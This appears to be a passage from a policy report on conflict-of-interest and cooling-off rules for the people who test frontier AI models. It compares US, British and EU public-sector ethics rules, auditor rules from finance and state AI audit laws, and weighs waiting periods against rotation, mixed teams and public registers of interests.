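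The American rule also makes an employee's reputation for honesty irrelevant to whether they should step aside, though people in a small community are likely to use it as a defense. Even if everyone at CAISI trusted R completely, an official would have to judge R's ties as if R were a stranger.

### Job talks and moves to a company

Federal employees must step aside from work that affects a company while they are seeking a job there, which can begin before any negotiations. If a company approaches an employee who is testing its model, and the employee suggests talking once the test is finished, the ethics rules already count that as seeking employment, because the employee has postponed the conversation rather than declined it. The employee would have to turn the company down or stop working on the test. This rule deals well with conflicts like the one in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic,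 when a team member was in job talks with the company. At CAISI, that person would normally have had to leave the project, and a colleague's review would not have been enough.

American law is much less strict about what staff do after they leave government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012), most of the restrictions on former officials concern representing a new employer to the government, and few prevent anyone from taking a job. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials* contains a permanent ban on representing a company in a specific matter that the person worked on for the government. HUD's *Post Government Employment*, the housing department's summary for its own staff, also describes a two-year ban covering matters that were under the person's responsibility in their last year.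 Former senior employees also can't lobby their old department about anything for a year.

R could therefore test A's model until Friday and start work at A on Monday. R could never lobby CAISI about that test on A's behalf, but could explain to A's engineers how CAISI's testers think and what they usually miss, as long as R revealed nothing confidential. The law barely restricts such advice, though it may be the part of a tester's move that most harms the evaluator.

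Bank examiners face a tougher rule. A senior examiner who oversaw a bank for at least two months in their final year of government work can't take a paid job there for a year after leaving. Congress could apply the same rule to CAISI staff who spend months on one company's models. They could still join a rival developer, a university or an evaluator.

These rules don't bar a former director from working for a company that the institute tests, so they allowed Elizabeth Kelly to join Anthropic after leading the American institute. But Fortune (2026) suggests that hiring several former Biden officials, including Kelly, may have worsened the company's relations with President Trump's technology advisers. Moves like hers can damage trust in an institute even when they are legal, especially when the government changes.

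### Temporary experts

A government institute might borrow a specialist for three months instead of hiring one. Federal agencies can appoint "special government employees", who do temporary work for up to 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. Section 208 applies to them too, including its rule on the financial interests of their regular employer. An engineer who stayed on A's payroll therefore couldn't test A's models under a temporary appointment.

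The law is more lenient toward temporary experts on formal advisory committees. An official can give them a waiver if the need for their help outweighs the potential conflict, even if the financial interest is substantial. CAISI could use such a committee to get advice on test design from people who would not qualify to run the tests. A temporary expert who joins the testing team needs the ordinary waiver, which is harder to justify.

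Agencies can also borrow people from universities and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the home organization keep paying some or all of their salary. For-profit companies can't lend staff under this act, but a nonprofit whose donors own AI shares might. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes a dispute over White House staff hired this way. The staff and an adviser to President Biden had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. This doesn't show that they were protecting anyone's investment, and none of them tested models for the American institute. But the same arrangement would allow an AI investor's money to indirectly support a tester's salary.

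### The British rules

AISI is part of a British government department, and its permanent staff are civil servants. Under the Civil Service Management Code, they must declare any business interests or shares that they could use their official position to benefit, including those of a spouse, partner or child. The department can then tell them to sell the shares, keep them or manage them in a particular way. The code has no equivalent of the American $15,000 limit and sets no fixed period during which someone must avoid dealing with a former employer.

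This gives AISI's managers more discretion than CAISI's. They could let R test A's model immediately, insist that R sell the shares and wait two years, or choose something in between. A breach is usually handled through workplace discipline, not the criminal courts.

Britain has stricter rules than the United States on the jobs officials take after leaving government. The Business Appointment Rules require senior civil servants to seek approval for outside jobs for two years after they leave. For more junior staff the period is usually one year, and they need approval only if the job raises particular concerns, such as recent official dealings with the new employer. A tester who had just assessed A would have had such dealings with it. The department can impose a waiting period, restrict the person's work or forbid them to lobby the government.

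Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised on the jobs that former ministers and the most senior officials could take after leaving government. The government closed it after years of complaints that it had no real power. The Civil Service Commission took over the officials' cases, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over the ministers'. Departments still decide nearly all other cases, so the change probably made little difference to ordinary AISI testers. Enforcement still depends mainly on employment contracts and the threat of embarrassment, which might not deter a company that badly wanted to hire someone.

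People on loan to the civil service from another organization generally come under the same appointment rules, unless they return to that organization and stay there. This exception makes sense for a university lecturer who goes back to teaching, but much less for an engineer on loan from A, whose return to A would be the main concern. Contractors aren't civil servants, so AISI has to put any restrictions in their contracts.

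### What researcher R could work on

The table assumes that R applies to each institute today, that A's shares are listed and that nobody grants a waiver or an exception.

| What R wants to do | At CAISI | At AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Test A's newest model | After selling the shares, turning down A's job approach and waiting three more months; possibly not while living with A's employee | When managers are satisfied with R's declared ties |
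| Test the model of A's main rival | After selling the shares and turning down the job approach, if the result could affect A's value | When managers are satisfied |
| Help write a testing standard for frontier developers only | After selling the shares and turning down the job approach | When managers are satisfied |
| Build general software for running tests | Immediately, in most cases | Immediately, in most cases |
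| Join A after testing its model | Immediately, with limits on contacting the government for A | After the department approves, possibly with a delay |

At CAISI, R would have to sell only enough shares to get below the limit. The three-month wait applies to work on A's own model but not to work on an industry-wide standard, because the former-employer rule covers only matters with specific parties. R could therefore help decide how CAISI tests every developer, including A, before being allowed to work on A's model. This is strange, since the design of a standard could benefit A for years.

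### The European AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The EU Staff Regulations bar its officials from handling any matter in which a personal interest, particularly a family or financial one, could impair their independence. They also can't keep a stake in a company that deals with the Commission if the stake is large enough that it might impair their independence. As in Britain, an official decides case by case whether an interest could do so.

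For two years after leaving, former officials must tell the Commission about any new job. If the job relates to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's interests, the Commission can forbid it or attach conditions. For a year after leaving, senior officials normally can't lobby their former colleagues on matters they used to handle. A tester who wanted to move from the AI Office to A would therefore face a real possibility of refusal, but a CAISI tester would not.

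The AI Act has separate rules for its scientific panel, a group of outside experts who can warn the AI Office about dangerous models. Members must be independent of *any* provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so a stake in one developer could disqualify someone from advising on another. R's $5 million would almost certainly keep R off the panel. Members must also publish a declaration of interests.

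The same criteria apply to outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model on its behalf. This could cause difficulties for private evaluators, because the Act doesn't specify whether an organization that depends on free access to companies' models counts as independent of those companies.

### What outsiders can find out

The public can learn much less about ordinary testers under the American and British systems. CAISI must release most section 208 waivers on request, but it can redact parts of them. Junior federal employees who have to report their finances usually do so confidentially. British departments publish some information about senior officials' interests and later jobs, but a tester who spends six months on one company's models may be too junior to be included.

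The best-known British case is that of Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed many AI start-ups. In 2023 he became chair of the government taskforce that turned into AISI, and the government announced that he had agreed to measures for managing his potential conflicts of interest. Public attention made such an announcement almost unavoidable for him, but it wouldn't for an unknown tester.

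The main public dispute about staff at CAISI, the American institute, concerns Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who led it for four days in April 2026 before he was removed. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August to ask for the specific justification for the removal. He wrote that many people blame the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

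Neither Khanna's letter nor the Commerce Department's account, as Mitchell reported it, mentions a breach of the ethics rules. If Burns had left Anthropic that spring, the impartiality rule would normally have barred him from matters involving the company until spring 2027. But the department could have made an exception, so the rules gave the government a way to keep him on.

Prosecutions are rare. Using federal enforcement data, TRAC lists two in fiscal year 2026 under *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a section of the U.S. Code that applies to around two million civilian employees. This could mean that employees mostly obey the law or that prosecutors miss most violations. Ethics officials probably prevent many more conflicts than the courts punish, because employees can ask them for advice before starting work.

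### Belief, political pressure and recruitment

Under a note to the American impartiality rule, employees need not step aside because of their political, religious or moral views. A CAISI tester can therefore test any company's model, whether they are convinced that AI will kill everyone or think this is nonsense. Critics of the AI safety community may find that unsatisfying, but if agencies could remove testers for their beliefs, each new administration could replace the staff with people who share its views, and the tests would become less trustworthy.

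These rules also do little about pressure from inside the government, because they concern an employee's private interests. A tester with no shares in any AI company and no friends at one could soften a report because a superior wanted it, without breaking any conflict-of-interest rule described above. According to ABC News, some critics fear that the American center's findings could be changed or played down to suit the technology industry now that its staff report to the White House. Supporters of the change think it could bring the center more attention and money.

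Nobody seems to have measured whether the rules deter recruits. Having to sell shares would deter some people from joining CAISI, particularly those who expect the price to keep rising, though the tax deferral reduces the cost. The one-year rule matters less because new staff can work on other companies in the meantime. Pay is probably a bigger obstacle, since the main federal pay scale tops out at around $200,000 and METR struggles to recruit even with salaries well above that.

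British and European rules place more of the burden on staff when they leave. A young researcher who hopes to spend two years at AISI and then join a company may worry that the department will delay the move, even if it rarely does. Clear published guidance on how long AISI testers usually have to wait would help.

Burns's removal may have done more to discourage applicants than any of these rules. Someone like R would have to sell nearly all of a $5 million stake to work on A at CAISI, and couldn't undo the sale if the job ended four days later.

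## Cooling-off periods and legal independence rules for private evaluators

A private evaluator can usually hire someone from an AI company and immediately have them work on that company's models. American government testers normally have to wait a year, but the published policies of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce set no waiting period, and neither does AEF-1. Several researchers want evaluators to adopt a waiting period, and early drafts of a California law included one.

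### Joining and leaving an evaluator

A cooling-off period can apply when someone joins an evaluator, when they leave it, or both. A joining rule keeps a recruit out of assessments of their former employer for a fixed time. This lets loyalties and grudges weaken, and makes the recruit less likely to have to judge their own work. A leaving rule makes a tester wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. The wait makes such a job less attractive during the assessment, so the tester has less reason to go easy on the company. It also gives the evaluator time to replace the test tasks it keeps secret before the company hires someone who knows them.

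A one-year joining rule would bar researcher R from assessing company A's models for another three months. If R then assessed A, a one-year leaving rule would bar R from taking a job at A until a year after the assessment. Neither rule would address R's shares or housemate.

A leaving rule can weaken good incentives along with bad ones. In the earlier example with ambiguous transcripts, going easy on A was worth $100,000 to R, and being thorough was worth $40,000 because good work might impress any employer. Suppose a year's wait makes a job worth a third as much to R, since few companies will hold a post open that long. If R has to wait only before joining A, going easy is worth about $33,000 and being thorough is still worth close to $40,000, so R does better by being thorough. If R also has to wait before joining A's competitors, being thorough is worth only about $13,000, so R does better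 by going easy.

### The one-year rule for company auditors

The closest existing model is section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accountant worked on the company's audit for that firm during the year before the new audit began. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule also covers other people who oversee the company's accounts, and exempts most of those who spent ten hours or less on the audit.

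If an auditor takes a job with a client too soon, the accounting firm loses the client and the company has to find a new firm, which is expensive and awkward. The firm and the company therefore both have a reason to wait, even though the law doesn't forbid the auditor to take the job.

Applying the auditor penalty to AI testing could backfire. If METR had to stop assessing Anthropic for a year whenever Anthropic hired one of its testers as head of safety, Anthropic could stop METR's assessments by making one attractive job offer. A listed company would have to find another auditor, but frontier companies mostly use evaluators voluntarily, so Anthropic might not have to replace METR. It would be safer to penalize the tester or the company that hires them. The rule for senior bank examiners does this by barring the examiner instead of the agency.

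People who move from a company to its accounting firm face a different restriction. The Commission bars them from any audit that covers a period when they worked at the company, rather than for a fixed length of time. An AI evaluator could similarly bar recruits from assessing any model or safeguard that their former employer was developing while they worked there. R would then probably be unable to assess A's newest model, but might be able to assess the next one. This would deal well with the risk of recruits judging their own work, but less well with friendships between recruits and former colleagues, which could outlast the restriction.

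Evidence on section 206 is thin, because Congress changed so much about auditing at once that the effect of one rule is hard to isolate. Most of the relevant studies cover job moves from auditors to clients before the law. In 2004, Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams found that companies with a former partner of their accounting firm among their officers or directors made larger unexplained adjustments to their profits and were more likely to just meet analysts' forecasts. Clive Lennox found in 2005 that companies were more likely to get a clean audit opinion if an executive had worked for the accounting firm. But in another 2005 study, Marshall Geiger and two colleagues found no sign of worse accounts at companies that had hired financial staff directly from their auditor.

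These results give some reason to worry about such ties, but little support for any particular waiting period. Neither Menon and Williams nor Lennox limited their study to people who had left within the past year, so the effects they found may well last longer than the one-year wait in section 206. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had left its auditor, Arthur Andersen, in 1991, several years before he got that job, so a one-year wait would not have affected him.

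### What the AI proposals recommend

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and the organizations that audit them, but they don't specify a length. Because there are so few experts, they allow exceptions if the auditor justifies and prominently discloses them. If a long wait would be prohibitive, someone who recently left a frontier company could work as a subcontractor with "a very specific technical remit" instead of leading the audit.

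R might, for example, explain how A stores the logs from its monitoring system and check that a colleague's script reads them correctly. The lead auditor would decide what to examine and whether the monitoring was good enough. Somebody has to enforce this limit on R's role, because R would be judging A's safety if R also explained why an odd gap in the logs was harmless.

Charnock and colleagues concentrate on evaluators who leave. They suggest that evaluators who work inside a developer could have to wait before joining it or one of its competitors. They also suggest that different evaluators could do successive reviews, so that testers are less likely to grow too close to the staff they assess.

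Both measures have drawbacks. Rotation disrupts continuity because each new tester has to learn the developer's systems, and it works only if the evaluator has enough people. Waiting periods restrict careers and could make recruitment harder. Charnock and colleagues also consider excluding everyone with past connections to a frontier developer, but think this would probably be impractical and undesirable because so few people have the expertise. They expect disclosure and case-by-case management to be particularly important instead.

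That is a good argument against a permanent ban, but a weaker one against a one-year recusal from a single company, because a recruit barred from assessing Anthropic can still assess OpenAI.

### Length, roles, pay and enforcement

A former employee's ties to a developer weaken during a cooling-off period, but their knowledge also goes out of date, and AI changes a lot in a year. No length of wait removes the ties and keeps all of the knowledge. A shorter wait would make more sense for an engineer who spent four months on data centers than for someone who ran a safety team for five years.

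Section 206 applies only to people who take senior financial jobs, because they prepare the accounts that their former colleagues will check. The equivalent at an AI company might be the head of safety or the author of its risk reports. But a tester can want an ordinary research job just as much. A rule about testers leaving for developers, if it is meant to prevent lenient reports, should therefore depend mainly on what the tester did in the assessment. It could cover everyone who graded evidence or wrote conclusions, but not people who managed the computers.

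Someone also has to bear the cost of the wait. Banks and investment firms often pay departing staff to stay at home, which is called garden leave. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had done this with some of its British staff for up to a year. If an evaluator lost five testers a year to AI companies and paid each of them $400,000 to wait, it would spend $2 million. METR could probably afford that, but a small organization might not be able to. A tester barred from only one company may not need the money, since they can work elsewhere. But if the rule covers every frontier company, an unpaid wait would put off many recruits.

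The hiring company could more easily afford to pay the departing evaluator during the cooling-off period. This arrangement would do little harm if the two sides first discussed it after the assessment. If they agreed on it during the assessment, it would amount to a job offer with a delayed start.

Evaluators can enforce joining rules fairly easily because the recruit works for them. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation, which could punish evaluators that ignore their own rules. Leaving rules are harder to enforce because the evaluator has little power over someone who has left. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so a tester's contractual promise to wait might be unenforceable. A draft bill, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California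 AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, would have overridden that law to impose a 12-month wait. Evaluators in California may therefore need new legislation to enforce a leaving rule.

### What a waiting period costs an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator has 30 technical staff, ten of whom it hired from AI companies in the past year. Four came from company A, three from B, two from C and one from D. All ten can judge whether a frontier training run looks normal, but only five of the other 20 can. The table shows how many people could assess each company, with the number who can judge a training run in parentheses.

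| Company | No rule | One-year recusal from former employer | One-year bar on all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 (15) | 26 (11) | 20 (5) |
| B | 30 (15) | 27 (12) | 20 (5) |
| C | 30 (15) | 28 (13) | 20 (5) |
| D | 30 (15) | 29 (14) | 20 (5) |

If each company needs three training specialists at the same time, the evaluator needs 12. Under the former-employer rule, it can still staff every assessment by reassigning people, for example by sending three of A's former staff to B and B's three to A, though this is less convenient. Under the bar on all companies, it has only five specialists, enough for one company.

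The evaluator would pay the ten barred employees $350,000 a year each, or $3.5 million in total. They could still build software or design general tests, but they couldn't do the work it had hired them for. If it had also hired ten people from AI companies the year before, a two-year bar on all companies would leave only ten staff who could assess any company.

The bar on all companies does avoid one problem with the former-employer rule, which may put A's former staff in charge of judging B, A's main rival. They might be too harsh. An evaluator could reduce this risk by letting recent recruits work on a rival's assessment but not lead it or write the conclusions. It would then have 20 possible leads for every company and could still use nearly all of its specialists.

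These figures also depend on the evaluator hiring from several companies. If all ten recruits had come from A, the former-employer rule would leave only five of the 15 training specialists to evaluate A, though all 15 could still evaluate the other companies. A joining rule therefore causes a much smaller staff shortage when the evaluator hires from a mixture of companies.

### What existing law requires

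Illinois has the most specific audit law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act, including whether it follows its own published safety framework. This requirement goes significantly further than the laws in California and New York (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

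The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, which could favor organizations that hire former company staff. The audit report must name everyone who worked on the audit, describe their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The company must publish a copy within 30 days, with trade secrets and security details redacted, but it would have trouble justifying the redaction of a tester's previous job on either ground.

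The act doesn't set a waiting period. An auditor could assign someone who left a company last week to that company's audit, as long as the report disclosed the conflict. But audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and those aren't yet settled for AI. If the profession adopted a one-year wait, Illinois could end up requiring one without changing the law.

Early drafts of AB 1405, a California bill on AI auditors, barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the version enacted in September replaced these fixed waiting periods. It bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a company while taking part in its audit. It also bars them from doing an audit if a financial, employment or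 other relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence.

The enacted rule would have covered the METR team member who discussed a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment, if the law had been in force and the assessment had counted as an audit under it. Turning down the offer would not have avoided a violation, because the rule also forbids negotiating. But a tester could apply for a job as soon as the audit ended. R's old job at A would come under the general test, and people could reasonably disagree about whether nine months is long enough.

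From 2029, AI auditors in California must register with the state, which can remove them from the register for violations and refer them to the attorney general. The law doesn't require AI companies to have audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) reports that an early version of the state's 2025 frontier AI law would have required annual audits, but the legislature removed that requirement. A companion to AB 1405 lets evaluators apply for official status as independent verification organizations. According to Kalkar and colleagues, applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use them.

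Accounts of New York's law differ. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent to Illinois's annual audit in New York or California. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York requires a single independent audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. Neither account describes a waiting period for auditors.

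The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which Charnock and colleagues quote, companies should ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The chapter sets no waiting period. A company that searches and can't find a suitable evaluator can go ahead without one if it takes the extra uncertainty into account. A strict waiting period could therefore backfire in Europe by making it easier for a company to claim that nobody suitable was available.

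Future American rules could be stricter. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have CAISI set conflict-of-interest requirements for licensed evaluators, which could include a cooling-off period. Anthropic's own proposal for regulation, published the same month, would require that individual reviewers have no "major conflicts of interest", but doesn't specify whether a recent job at the developer counts as one.

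### Waiting periods that protect company secrets

AI companies have their own reason to want cooling-off periods, which is to protect their intellectual property. A tester who spends six months inside Anthropic may learn how it trains its models, and that knowledge would be valuable to OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues list contractual cooling-off periods among the possible protections, alongside vetting and limits on what testers can take off-site.

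To protect its secrets, Anthropic needs a cooling-off period that stops testers from joining rivals, but the evaluator needs one that stops them from joining Anthropic, so that the assessment stays independent. If the contract contains only the ban that Anthropic wants, Anthropic becomes the one frontier company that a tester can join straight after the assessment, which gives the tester even more reason to please it.

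Charnock and colleagues' version covers both the developer and its competitors, so it avoids this problem, but it temporarily rules out nearly every job in frontier AI. That is a heavy restriction for a tester who saw only a few transcripts. An evaluator could instead limit the ban on joining rivals to people who saw specific commercial secrets, such as training methods, and end it when those secrets go out of date. Confidentiality agreements would still apply to everyone else.

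Companies might also cite secrecy to influence who assesses them. OpenAI could reasonably worry about letting in someone who left Anthropic last month and might go back. But if it could reject anyone who had recently worked for a competitor, it could also keep out the people best able to find its mistakes. An independent body could settle such objections, or rules could require the company to publish how many testers it had turned away and why.

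### Alternatives to waiting

One advantage of rotation is that nobody has to give up a job. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) survey audit systems in other fields and treat rotation as one part of auditors' independence, together with who selects and pays them. The time lost to rotation depends heavily on how often testers move. If a tester needs two months to learn a company's systems, yearly rotation uses up a sixth of the time and quarterly rotation uses up two thirds. Rotation also exposes more testers to each company's secrets, and it doesn't help when a tester already wants to work there. Where an evaluator can't rotate people, Charnock and colleagues suggest that other staff who don't work inside the company periodically review the findings. This takes fewer resources, but those reviewers may not be allowed to see the most important evidence.

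Mixed teams keep more of the expertise. In the staffing example, an evaluator could assess A with three specialists from other companies and let one of A's former employees answer their technical questions. If two people with no ties to A have to agree on every conclusion, a biased explanation would have to convince both of them. For technical attacks, a mixed team is probably better than a long cooling-off period, but it is probably worse for overall judgments.

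Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors' signatures, but the evidence on whether this improves audits is mixed. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found in 2013 that audits improved, and cost more, after Britain required the lead partner's signature. However, a 2019 study by Lauren Cunningham and three colleagues found little evidence that quality improved when the United States began publishing lead partners' names without requiring them to sign the audit report. An AI evaluator's signature may also carry less weight than an accountant's, because an accountant can lose a license and most AI testers don't have one.

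Public registers of interests would cost much less than a waiting period and wouldn't keep anyone from working. They wouldn't stop a tester from going easy on a future employer, but they could make such leniency easier to notice. A register could list each tester's past jobs and assessments, along with any new jobs for two years after the tester left. If three of the five people who had judged Anthropic's safeguards joined Anthropic within that time, readers could go back to their reports. After some years, researchers could also compare testers who joined the companies they had assessed with those who didn't, as the studies of credit analysts and patent examiners did. California's registry could collect this information, but the state would have to ask for individual testers' later jobs as well as the names of the organizations that employ them.
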